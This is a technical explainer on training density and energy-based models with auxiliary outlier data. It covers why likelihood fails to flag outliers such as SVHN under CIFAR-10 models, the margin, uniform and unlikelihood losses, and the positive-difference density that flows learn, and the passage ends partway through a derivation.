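# Training Density and Energy-Based Models with Auxiliary Outlier Data

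## Why do density models need to be told what an outlier looks like?

A density model assigns every possible input a probability or, for continuous data, a probability density, with the total fixed at one. Engineers use these models to detect outliers, which are inputs unlike the training data, such as a defect that no camera on the production line has recorded before or a scan from a hospital with different equipment. The usual method is to fit the model to normal examples only and flag inputs with low density. This can fail badly for images, because a model fitted to one kind of picture may assign a higher density to a quite different kind than to its own training data. Outlier exposure, a remedy introduced in 2018, adds a second dataset of stand-in outliers to training and penalises the model for rating them as likely.

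The normal examples are called in-distribution data, and the stand-ins are called auxiliary outliers. Test outliers are used only for evaluation. Ideally they differ in kind from the auxiliary outliers, because nobody knows in advance what outliers will appear in deployment.

### Three families of model

Density models differ mainly in how they keep the total at one. An autoregressive model does it with the chain rule of probability. It takes the pixels of an image (or the words of a text) in a fixed order, predicts each from the earlier ones, and multiplies the predictions:

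$$p(x) = \prod_{i} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Each factor is an ordinary distribution over the values of one pixel, so the product is automatically normalised. PixelCNN and its successor PixelCNN++ are the standard examples for images.

A normalizing flow passes the whole input through an invertible function $f$ whose output $z$ should follow a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of the input:

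$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|$$

The first term measures how probable the transformed point is under the Gaussian. The second, the volume term, corrects for stretching. If $f$ spreads a small neighbourhood over twice the volume, the volume term doubles the input's density. RealNVP and Glow, two flows for images, appear throughout the literature on outlier detection.

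An energy-based model drops the built-in normalisation. A network computes a single number $E(x)$, the energy, and the density is

$$p(x) = \frac{\exp(-E(x))}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int \exp(-E(x))\,dx$$

Low energy means high density. Nobody can compute $Z$ for realistic images, but it is the same for every input, so energy ranks inputs exactly as the negative log density would. Training is still difficult because the gradient of the likelihood involves samples from the model itself, as *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains.

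All three families can learn by maximum likelihood, which adjusts the parameters to maximise the average log density of the training examples. This brings the model as close to the true data distribution as its form allows, in terms of Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another).

### Scoring an input and grading the score

Detecting outliers with a trained model requires an outlier score, a number that ranks inputs from normal to anomalous. For density models the obvious choice is the negative log-likelihood, $-\log p(x)$, which is large when the density is small. Researchers usually divide it by the size of the input. With logarithms to base two, the result is in bits per pixel or, if each colour channel is counted separately, bits per dimension. A lossless compression scheme built on the model would use about that many bits for each value,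 so an outlier should take more bits to encode than a normal input.

The standard grade for an outlier score $s$ is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, give the most useful reading of it. Draw one outlier and one normal example at random; the AUROC is the probability that the outlier has the higher score:

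$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\left[\, s(x_{\text{out}}) > s(x_{\text{in}}) \,\right]$$

A perfect detector scores 100% and an uninformative one scores 50%. A score far below 50% means the detector's ranking is informative but reversed.

### The likelihood failure

The expectation that outliers get low density dates back to at least 1994, when Christopher Bishop suggested that a network could refuse to classify any input whose density was too low. Deep density models made this idea look practical for images in the 2010s, until *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested it. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and measured its likelihood on SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street. Glow assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers, at 2.39 bits per dimension, than to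 unseen CIFAR-10 images, at 3.46 (fewer bits mean higher likelihood).

Images in both datasets have 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, or 3,072 dimensions, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image in favour of the wrong dataset. The whole histogram of SVHN likelihoods lies to the right of the CIFAR-10 histogram, so a few unusual images do not explain the gap. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same inversion with a Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST (grey pictures of clothing), which assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits. They also found it with models trained on celebrity faces and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and with other types of generative model, namely PixelCNN and variational autoencoders. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows left the gap almost unchanged, and stopping training early would not have avoided it at any point. Hyunsun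 Choi and Eric Jang independently reported the CIFAR-10 and SVHN result in the same year.

The likelihood failure is the tendency of models trained by maximum likelihood to rate some outliers above normal data. In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) measured an AUROC of 8.8% for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN. This means that when a CIFAR-10 photograph was paired with an SVHN house number, the model rated the house number as more normal in more than nine pairs out of ten.

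Flagging inputs with suspiciously high likelihood instead would improve detection for this pair of datasets but worsen it for others. The same CIFAR-10 model scored 69.3% against LSUN, a dataset of scenes, and reversing the score would lower that to 30.7%. The failure is also not symmetric, since a Glow trained on SVHN detects CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 98.3%. The direction of the error depends on which outliers turn up, which the user of a detector does not know.

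### Smooth images are cheap

A difference in variance may explain the asymmetry. Nalisnick and colleagues noticed that SVHN's pixel values have roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10's but a smaller variance. For a simplified flow, in which the volume term is the same for every input, a second-order approximation predicts that the dataset with the smaller variance receives the higher likelihood, whatever the parameter values. When they reduced the variance by moving pixel values towards mid-grey, the likelihood of both datasets rose. Their Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave its highest likelihood to images of one constant colour, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

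A more general account runs through entropy, which measures how spread out or unpredictable a distribution is. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, take up a decomposition that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem published in 2022. Let $P$ be the in-distribution data, $Q$ the outliers and $p_\theta$ the model. The average advantage of normal data in log-likelihood is

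$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta] = D_{KL}(Q \| p_\theta) - D_{KL}(P \| p_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P)$$

Even when the model fits its training distribution well, so that $D_{KL}(P \| p_\theta)$ is close to zero, the advantage can be negative if the outliers have much lower entropy $H(Q)$ than the normal data. Kim and Yoon tested this by adding faint random noise to SVHN images, which raises their entropy and makes them harder to compress, although they still show house numbers. As the noise grew, the AUROC of a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose from its usual low value to nearly 100%.

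However, the formula's first term, $D_{KL}(Q \| p_\theta)$, favours correct detection and would be very large if the model assigned almost no density to house numbers. The ranking can flip only if the model assigns them considerable density, and the formula alone does not explain why a model of animals and vehicles would do so.

### Low-level features dominate the likelihood

The best-supported answer is that most of an image's likelihood comes from properties that have little to do with what the image shows. Neighbouring pixels have similar colours in nearly every natural picture. A model that learns this from photographs of horses can also apply it to house numbers. Because this pattern affects the likelihood of thousands of pixels, it outweighs the evidence about which objects are in the image.

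In one test, Schirrmeister and colleagues trained separate Glow models on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred other classes), on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and on 80 Million Tiny Images, a large and varied collection scraped from the web. The rank correlation between the models' likelihoods exceeded 0.96 for every pair, even for the model trained on house numbers and the one trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. If likelihood reflected the content of the training set, the models should have ranked images differently.

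The next step was to find out what the models agree on. A crude substitute for likelihood, based only on how far each pixel differs from the mean of its 3×3 neighbourhood, had a rank correlation above 0.83 with the output of the full models. For small Glow models restricted to 8×8-pixel patches, the correlation was above 0.95. Perhaps the most telling test used the Fourier transform, which splits an image into amplitudes (how much fine and coarse variation it contains) and phases (where that variation sits). An image that combines the amplitudes of one picture with the phases of another looks to a human like the picture that supplied the phases, but its Glow likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with that of the picture that supplied the amplitudes and below 0.05 with that of the picture that supplied the phases.

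Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found a mechanism inside the flows that produces this behaviour. RealNVP and Glow consist of coupling layers. Each layer divides the input into a part $x_{\text{id}}$, which it leaves alone, and a part $x_{\text{change}}$, which it shifts and scales by amounts computed from the first part:

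$$y_{\text{change}} = \bigl(x_{\text{change}} + t(x_{\text{id}})\bigr) \cdot \exp\bigl(s(x_{\text{id}})\bigr)$$

The layer contributes the sum of the values $s$ to the volume term, so training favours large scales. But a large scale also pushes the output far from the centre of the Gaussian, where density is low, unless the bracket is close to zero. The bracket is close to zero when $-t(x_{\text{id}})$ accurately predicts the hidden pixels. A flow therefore gives high likelihood to any image whose hidden pixels it can predict from the visible ones. In the usual design, the two parts alternate like the squares of a chessboard, so every hidden pixel has visible neighbours. Kirichenko and colleagues showed that a flow trained on pictures of clothing fills in the pixels of handwritten digits just as accurately, although its training data contained no digits.

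According to this explanation, the architecture is partly responsible, and an experiment by Schirrmeister and colleagues supports that. They replaced the convolutions in Glow, which respond to local patterns, with fully connected layers. The new model fit the normal data, Fashion-MNIST, less well (4.8 bits per dimension against 2.9) but was far better at detecting handwritten digits as outliers (an AUROC of 81% against 15%).

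### How general the failure is

Later work has found the same pattern beyond the models of 2018. Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, systematically varied image complexity, measured by compressed file size, and concluded from five flow architectures that simpler images receive higher likelihood. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, behave similarly. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for the images to which these models assign the highest likelihood and obtained blank, blurred or cartoon-like pictures, even though the training data contained no cartoons. On a dataset of faces, the correlation between estimated likelihood and the amount of information in the image was 97%. The pattern also appears in brain recordings. *OOD Detection for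 EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports higher likelihoods for signals distorted by resampling than for intact ones, with the highest likelihoods for the most heavily smoothed signals.

Making a density model larger or fitting it better does not necessarily improve its outlier detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compares RealNVP models of different sizes trained on celebrity faces. Models that assigned higher likelihood to faces were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images as outliers.

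Density models do not always fail this way, however. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, compared a simple flow with 13 other detectors on 47 tabular datasets. The flow's plain likelihood had the highest average AUROC, 85.8%. They attribute the difference from images to dimension and correlation, since most of these tables have fewer than a hundred columns, and the columns depend on one another less than neighbouring pixels do. Their conclusion that the failure is rare depends partly on their definition, which counts a case only when most rival detectors do clearly better. On one dataset the flow tended to rank outliers as more normal than the normal data, but this did not count because most of its rivals did the same. Even so, the results suggest that the failure arises in high-dimensional data with strong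 local structure, with images the main example.

### What normal data cannot settle

A more basic reason why more training on normal data need not help is that maximum likelihood rewards density only at the training examples. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that its true optimum would place all density on those examples and none on anything else, including new images of the same kind. No practical model comes near that optimum, so some density always ends up elsewhere. Moving that density from house numbers to another region far from the training examples would not change the training loss. Where it goes depends on the architecture, and in convolutional models it goes to smooth images.

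Using likelihood as a score also makes a hidden assumption about outliers. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that likelihood is the optimal detector if outliers are distributed uniformly over the input space. Nearly all uniformly distributed images would look like television static, which images of house numbers do not resemble. Ranking inputs by density alone therefore relies on a poor assumption about what outliers look like, and it seems reasonable to replace it with examples of outliers.

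### Outlier exposure

This is what Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. They reasoned that modelling the full distribution of complex data is hard, whereas a network can learn useful cues for telling normal inputs from others if training includes some of the others. Let $f$ be the model, $\mathcal{L}$ its original loss, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}$ the in-distribution data and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}^{\text{OE}}$ the auxiliary outliers. Training then minimises

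$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}}\Bigl[\mathcal{L}(f(x),y) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}^{\text{OE}}}\bigl[\mathcal{L}_{\text{OE}}(f(x'),f(x),y)\bigr]\Bigr]$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss, and the second is the outlier loss, weighted by $\lambda$. The labels $y$ matter only for classifiers. A density model's original loss is the negative log-likelihood, and its outlier loss compares the log-likelihood of an auxiliary outlier $x'$ with that of a normal example $x$. The formula leaves the exact form of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{OE}}$ open, and much of the later work consists of different choices for it.

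For models of CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues took the auxiliary outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images and removed every picture that also occurs in the CIFAR datasets. They also kept the auxiliary outliers disjoint from the test outliers. Otherwise, a good result would show only that a network can learn to recognise a dataset it has trained on.

The first question about the method is therefore whether the penalty transfers to new outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues found that it does. With PixelCNN++, the average AUROC over eight kinds of test outlier rose from 65.8% to 83.7%. But no auxiliary dataset covers every possible outlier, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that features that separate normal data from one set of outliers often fail on another.

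The penalty may lower the likelihood of the auxiliary outliers without curing the likelihood failure. Kirichenko and colleagues showed that a flow can give one dataset high likelihood and another low likelihood when trained to do so, so success on the auxiliary outliers is little evidence about the rest of the input space. The model's likelihoods might now depend on what the images show, but the model might just as easily have learned to give low likelihood to one large family of images, while still giving a smooth image unlike those in either dataset a higher likelihood than the normal data.

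## How is an autoregressive model trained to give outliers low likelihood?

Hendrycks and colleagues tested outlier exposure on autoregressive models of images and text. They penalized the image models unless auxiliary outliers had clearly lower likelihood than normal images, and penalized the text models for any confident prediction on an auxiliary outlier.

### The margin loss

For images, Hendrycks and colleagues used PixelCNN++, which they first trained on CIFAR-10 by maximum likelihood. The model predicts each pixel with a mixture of bell-shaped curves. Each curve's centre is a guess at the pixel's value and its width expresses uncertainty, so an image gets high likelihood when the guesses are accurate and the curves are narrow. *Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) reports that a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 predicts pixels more accurately in SVHN house numbers than in CIFAR-10 photographs.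 This fits the AUROC of 15.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues measured against SVHN before outlier exposure.

They then fine-tuned the model for two epochs (passes through the training data), using 80 Million Tiny Images as auxiliary outliers. The outlier loss for a normal image $x_{\text{in}}$ and an auxiliary outlier $x_{\text{out}}$ is

$$\max\bigl(0,\; \text{num\_pixels} + \text{nll}(x_{\text{in}}) - \text{nll}(x_{\text{out}})\bigr)$$

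Here nll is the negative log-likelihood of the whole image, which is also the outlier score. The number of pixels serves as the margin, so the outlier has to score at least one unit per pixel more than the normal image before the loss disappears. Some invented scores, all per pixel, show how this works:

| Normal image | Outlier | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.2 | 1 + 3.0 − 2.2 = 1.8 |
| 3.0 | 3.5 | 1 + 3.0 − 3.5 = 0.5 |
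| 3.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 6.0 | 7.0 | 0 |

In the first row, the model ranks the two images in the wrong order. For a CIFAR-sized image of 1,024 pixels, the loss of 1.8 per pixel adds up to about 1,843. In the second row, the ranking is correct but the gap is too small. The loss is zero once the outlier's score reaches 4.0, and raising the score further has no effect on it.

While the loss is positive, its gradient is the gradient of $\text{nll}(x_{\text{in}})$ minus the gradient of $\text{nll}(x_{\text{out}})$. Each training step therefore makes the normal image more likely and the outlier less likely. The two gradients have equal weight, which doesn't depend on how badly the pair violates the margin. Local patterns that both images share, such as smooth surfaces, dominate an image's likelihood. When a change to the model would improve its predictions of these patterns equally in both images,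 the two gradients cancel, so training focuses on what distinguishes the normal image from the outlier.

An autoregressive model can use that difference only gradually. It predicts the first pixel without context, so that prediction is the same for every image. Later predictions can get worse for outliers only if the earlier pixels show that the image is an outlier. They get worse when the predicted values move away from the true ones or when the predicted distributions widen. Fine-tuning in effect builds a classifier into the model, which lowers the likelihood of images it identifies as outliers.

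### Why the loss does not fix the level

The last row of the table shows a weakness of the margin loss, which is zero even though both images are much less likely than in the first row. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change the loss, so a model could keep it low while its likelihood for normal data falls sharply.

The ordinary training loss prevents this. The outlier exposure objective includes the negative log-likelihood of normal images as well as the penalty, and this term keeps pulling their scores down after the margin loss has reached zero. Moving from the third row to the fourth would not reduce the penalty and would raise the ordinary loss by 3.0 per pixel. The short fine-tuning also limits how far the model can move.

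Experience with language models suggests that this safeguard is necessary. *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (2022) uses the same kind of margin loss to make a text model's better outputs more likely than its worse ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train language models on human preferences, also uses a pairwise loss, which depends on the difference between the log-probabilities of a preferred and a rejected answer, relative to a frozen copy of the model. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes cases where this loss falls steadily while the preferred answer becomes less probable. This can happen even in training on a single prompt with one-word answers, and the lost probability sometimes goes to answers that mean the opposite. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that the likelihoods of preferred and rejected answers both drop sharply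 after DPO, including on test data.

The equivalent in an image model would be a shift of probability from both the photographs and the auxiliary outliers to some third kind of image. The ordinary likelihood term discourages the model from lowering the probability of the photographs, but it does not control where the probability taken from the auxiliary outliers goes.

### Results on images

Hendrycks and colleagues evaluated the model on eight kinds of test outlier. They reported the following AUROC values, in per cent, apart from the last row, which follows from the mean:

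| Test outliers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 15.8 | 75.8 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs of other classes) | 52.4 | 68.5 |
| Rademacher noise | 44.2 | 56.5 |
| Mean of all eight | 65.8 | 83.7 |
| Mean of the other five | 82.8 | 93.8 |

The reversal on SVHN is the most striking result because the auxiliary outliers included no SVHN images. It accounts for about two fifths of the improvement in the average. Without SVHN, the average would still have risen substantially, from about 73% to 85%.

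The model remains weak on Rademacher noise, in which every value is randomly one of two extremes. A human would easily see this noise as an outlier, but each value carries only one bit of information, whereas Glow needed 3.46 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 photographs. By the entropy argument, a model can therefore encode such noise in few bits and give it high likelihood. The auxiliary outliers are pictures from the web and probably contain little that would train the model to give this noise low likelihood.

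The results look weaker on a second measure, FPR95, which is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. Hendrycks and colleagues treat outliers as the positive class, so FPR95 is the share of normal images that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the outliers. With SVHN's images of house numbers as the outliers, fine-tuning lowered this share from 98.8% to 86.9%. A detector that flagged inputs at random would have an FPR95 of 95%, so the original model did worse than chance and the fine-tuned model does only about eight points better than chance.

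The two measures are compatible because AUROC takes all pairs of images into account, while FPR95 depends on the outliers that are hardest to detect. Many house numbers now score higher than typical photographs, but a sizeable minority still score as very normal.

Papers use the same name for different errors, so comparing such figures requires checking the definition. In *AP-OOD*, a study of outlier detection in text, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) choose the threshold that accepts 95% of normal examples and count the outliers it also accepts.

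Repeating the image experiment would require some reconstruction, because the code repository *outlier exposure*, by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, lists code for the text experiments and for classifiers but none for PixelCNN++. The repository also provides a cleaned subset of 300,000 images as an alternative to 80 Million Tiny Images. Hendrycks and colleagues removed images that belong to the CIFAR classes or to the classes of two scene datasets, and images with divisive metadata. A rerun with this subset would use different auxiliary outliers, so its results might not match those of 2018.

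### Uniform predictions for text

Hendrycks and colleagues trained language models on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and used WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, as auxiliary outliers. Instead of comparing two likelihoods, they penalised every prediction on WikiText-2 that differs from the uniform distribution, which gives each of the $V$ tokens (words or characters) in the vocabulary the same probability. At position $t$ the penalty is the cross-entropy

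$$-\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V} \log p(v \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The loss reaches its minimum, $\log V$, when all tokens are equally probable, and it does not depend on which token actually comes next in the outlier. The model therefore learns to spread its probability evenly over all tokens after a passage of this kind.

Uniform predictions give outliers a low likelihood because they spread probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, each word gets a probability of one in 10,000, which corresponds to a negative log-likelihood of 13.3 bits per word. For comparison, the best model in *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (2016) reached a perplexity of 70.9 on Penn Treebank, meaning it was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 71 equally likely words. That corresponds to about 6.1 bits per word. If the flattening carries over to other unfamiliar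 text, that text will have about twice as many bits per word as normal text. However, flattening also raises the probability of any word that the model considered less likely than one in 10,000.

The word-level model's average AUROC rose from 81.2% to 99.2%, and the character-level model's from 77.5% to 86.3%. The share of pairs ranked wrongly therefore fell from 18.8% to 0.8% for the word-level model, but only from 22.5% to 13.7% for the character-level model.

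Part of the word-level gain may come from how the datasets were prepared. According to *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models*, the usual version of Penn Treebank is all lower case, has no punctuation, replaces every number with the letter N and keeps only the 10,000 most frequent words. WikiText-2 keeps capitals, punctuation and numbers, and has a vocabulary of 33,278 words, so a single comma is enough to tell the two apart. If the model converts WikiText-2 to the Penn Treebank vocabulary, commas and capitalised names become unknown-word markers, and an unusual number of these is just as easy to notice.

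Using new datasets as test outliers does not rule out this explanation, because any ordinary text that keeps its commas and capitals would be detectable in the same way. The smaller gain at character level is consistent with it, since a character-level model does not need to replace rare words with a single conspicuous marker. Distinguishing the detection of unfamiliar content from that of unfamiliar formatting would require repeating the word-level experiment with all datasets prepared identically.

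### Unlikelihood training and the question of bounds

The most obvious penalty would be the ordinary likelihood loss with its sign reversed. This method, called gradient ascent, has been tested thoroughly in machine unlearning, which tries to make a language model forget selected texts. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) describes it as a key component of many unlearning methods. But the loss has no lower limit, because the log of a probability keeps falling as the probability approaches zero. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) warns that this often makes gradients explode and the model collapse.

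Unlikelihood training avoids the problem with a different formula. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, developed it to stop language models from repeating themselves. For an unwanted token $c$ with probability $p(c)$, the penalty is

$$-\log\bigl(1 - p(c)\bigr)$$

This penalty is zero when the token has no probability and grows without limit as the probability approaches one. Welleck and colleagues added it to the ordinary likelihood loss and treated tokens that had already occurred in the preceding text as unwanted. On Wikipedia articles, the share of repeated four-word sequences in the model's most probable continuations fell from 44.2% to 28.3%. Perplexity on normal text rose only from 25.64 to 26.91, so the likelihood term largely preserved the fit to normal data. They did not test the method on outlier detection, but it could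 be used for that by treating each token of an auxiliary outlier as unwanted.

The penalties differ most in their gradients. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token and converts these scores into probabilities. The table compares the size of each penalty's gradient with respect to the logits, ignoring the penalty's weight in the total loss. In the first three rows, $p$ is the probability of the outlier's actual next token.

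| Penalty | Strength of the push | Where it stops | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | $1 - p$, downwards | nowhere | none |
| Margin loss | $1 - p$, downwards | when the gap equals the margin | 0 |
| Unlikelihood | $p$, downwards | fades as $p$ approaches 0 | 0 |
| Uniform prediction | difference between each token's probability and $1/V$ | when all tokens are equally probable | $\log V$ |

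The gradient ascent penalty can never rise above zero but has no lower bound, so training can reduce it forever. The other three penalties have a lower bound but no upper bound. The margin loss's lower bound gives less protection than it seems to, because the two likelihoods it compares can still fall together without limit.

If an outlier token has a probability of 1%, the margin loss pushes its logit down with a strength of 0.99 as long as the margin is not met, while unlikelihood pushes with a strength of 0.01. At a probability of 99%, the strengths are reversed, so unlikelihood concentrates on tokens that the model predicts with confidence. This could help against the likelihood failure, which arises because a model predicts the smooth parts of outliers too well. But unlikelihood does not guarantee any particular gap between normal data and outliers.

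The penalty also does not make the model less certain. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and the penalty removes the first. If the other two grow in proportion, they rise to 80% and 20%, and the entropy of the prediction falls from 1.36 to 0.72 bits. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) makes the same criticism of gradient ascent, which suppresses the target token but may leave the model just as confident about another. The uniform loss avoids this by setting a target probability for every token.

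Several recent unlearning methods have arrived at similar solutions. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's prediction to the uniform distribution and shows that this amounts to maximising entropy:

$$D_{KL}(P_t \,\|\, U) = \log V - H(P_t)$$

The newer loss swaps the roles of the two distributions in the 2018 cross-entropy. The 2018 loss weights all tokens equally, so it becomes very large if the model assigns near-zero probability to even a few of them. The newer loss weights tokens by the model's own probabilities and can never exceed $\log V$.

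*BLADE* (2026) combines the uniform target with the cut-off of the margin loss. Its penalty is $\max(0, \tau \log V - H(P_t))$, averaged over the tokens, where $\tau$ is a fraction between zero and one. Once the entropy of a prediction reaches that fraction of its maximum, the gradient for that token is exactly zero, so the loss does not keep flattening predictions that are already nearly flat. The loss is also bounded above and below.

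Unlearning methods offer useful evidence about stability, but they should affect the selected texts and as little else as possible. Outlier exposure is useful only if its effect spreads to outliers that were not in the training data, so a loss that works well for unlearning may not generalize enough for outlier exposure.

### Later work on autoregressive models

Few researchers appear to have followed up the PixelCNN++ experiment directly, but at least one paper has followed up the text experiment. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) applies the uniform loss to recurrent language models, with sentences from film reviews as normal data and WikiText-2 again as auxiliary outliers. It reports that the auxiliary outliers improve detection and that blending them into a more varied set improves it further.

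Other work keeps the auxiliary outliers but gives up likelihood as the score. Hofmann and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and train a small detector on its embeddings, the internal vectors that represent each token. The detector computes a squared distance $d^2$ from the normal data. For normal texts the loss is $d^2$, and for auxiliary outliers it is

$$-\log\bigl(1 - \exp(-d^2)\bigr)$$

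This has the same form as the unlikelihood penalty, with $\exp(-d^2)$ in place of the token's probability. Here $\exp(-d^2)$ represents the probability that the text is normal, not a density over texts. In experiments with a news summarisation model, detection improved as the number of auxiliary outliers grew to 10,000.

Their comparison also shows why one might abandon likelihood here. They tested perplexity as an outlier score, computed on the model's summary, not the article. Perplexity, which uses no auxiliary outliers, had a mean AUROC of 63.75%, against 96.39% for their detector on the embeddings of the same output. With CNN and Daily Mail articles as the outliers, perplexity scored 41.65%, worse than chance. In translation the gap was much smaller, at 72.25% against 77.38%. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the difference between tasks to the freedom each allows. An article has many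 good summaries, so even a normal summary can have low probability, whereas a source sentence largely determines its translation.

One current approach for images still uses an autoregressive density, but models feature vectors instead of pixels. *Spatial Autoregressive Modeling of DINOv3 Embeddings for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) first converts medical scans into a grid of feature vectors with DINOv3, a pretrained vision network. An autoregressive model then predicts each vector from those above it and to its left, and the negative log-likelihood of each vector indicates how anomalous that part of the scan is. The model is trained only on healthy scans, without auxiliary outliers. Because it does not predict individual pixels, it needs no penalty to counteract their local patterns, but it relies on DINOv3 to preserve the signs of disease.

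## What does a normalizing flow learn when likelihood is pushed down on a second dataset?

Normalizing flows compute exact log-likelihoods, so they allow the most direct form of outlier exposure, which is to raise the log-likelihood of in-distribution data and lower that of auxiliary outliers. *Positive Difference Distribution for Image Outlier Detection* (Schmier, Koethe and Straehle, 2023; first released in 2022) showed that the optimal density under this objective is the positive difference, which is the in-distribution density minus the outlier density, set to zero where negative and rescaled to integrate to one. However, the loss used to derive this result has no minimum, and the modification that makes training possible also changes the optimal density.

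### A loss that can fall forever

Let $p$ be the density of the in-distribution data, $q$ that of the auxiliary outliers and $r$ that of the model. The loss is

$$L(r) = -\mathbb{E}_{p}[\log r(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log r(x)] = -\int \bigl(p(x)-q(x)\bigr)\,\log r(x)\,dx$$

The right-hand side depends on the two densities only through their difference. Raising $r$ where $p$ is larger lowers the loss, as does lowering $r$ where $q$ is larger, and the loss has no lower limit, as with gradient ascent in unlearning. Flows can easily reach very low losses because the log density of a Gaussian falls with half the squared distance from its centre. Ignoring the volume term, moving an outlier's output from a distance of 100 to 1,000 takes its log density from about −5,000 to about −500,000.

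A world with four possible inputs makes the problem concrete:

| Input | $p$ | $q$ | $p-q$ | Positive difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

The loss is $-0.4 \log r_A - 0.1 \log r_B + 0.1 \log r_C + 0.4 \log r_D$. If the model gives C and D a probability of $10^{-10}$ each and splits the rest between A and B in the ratio 4 to 1, the loss is about −11.3. At $10^{-100}$ it is about −114.9, and it keeps falling without bound as the probabilities of C and D approach zero.

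### The positive difference

The theorem concerns how the model divides its probability among the inputs that are more common in normal data. If the probabilities of C and D are fixed at some tiny value, the remaining problem is to minimise $-0.4 \log r_A - 0.1 \log r_B$ with $r_A + r_B$ held constant. This is ordinary maximum likelihood with weights 0.4 and 0.1 in place of data frequencies, so the best split is 4 to 1. As the probabilities of C and D shrink towards zero, the solution approaches (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0).

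The general case works in the same way. A Lagrange multiplier $k$ enforces the total of one, and setting the derivative with respect to $r(x)$ to zero gives $(p(x)-q(x))/r(x) = k$ wherever $p$ exceeds $q$. Elsewhere no positive density satisfies the condition, and the loss pushes $r$ to zero. The result is

$$r^*(x) = \frac{\max\bigl(p(x)-q(x),\,0\bigr)}{k}, \qquad k = \int \max\bigl(p(x)-q(x),\,0\bigr)\,dx$$

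The quantity $k$ measures how far apart the two distributions are. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. In the example, $k$ is 0.5.

$r^*$ is a limit, not a minimiser, and the preference for it is weak. An even split between A and B gives a loss only 0.096 higher than the 4-to-1 split, and the model can offset the difference by making C and D about 18% less likely. An optimiser that keeps lowering the likelihood of outliers is therefore under little pressure to get the shape of the normal data right.

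*Contrastive Normalizing Flows for Uncertainty-Aware Parameter Estimation* (Elsharkawy and Kahn, 2025) derives a version with a weight $c$ on the outlier term, which replaces $p - q$ by $p - cq$. An input then keeps density only if it is more than $c$ times as common in normal data as among the outliers. With $c = 0.5$, the four inputs get about (0.64, 0.29, 0.07, 0). With $c = 2$, only A keeps any density, because B is just one and a half times as common in normal data.

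Normal examples hidden among the auxiliary outliers do no harm in theory. If the second dataset is a mixture $(1-\mu)p + \mu q$, its difference from $p$ is

$$p - (1-\mu)p - \mu q = \mu\,(p-q)$$

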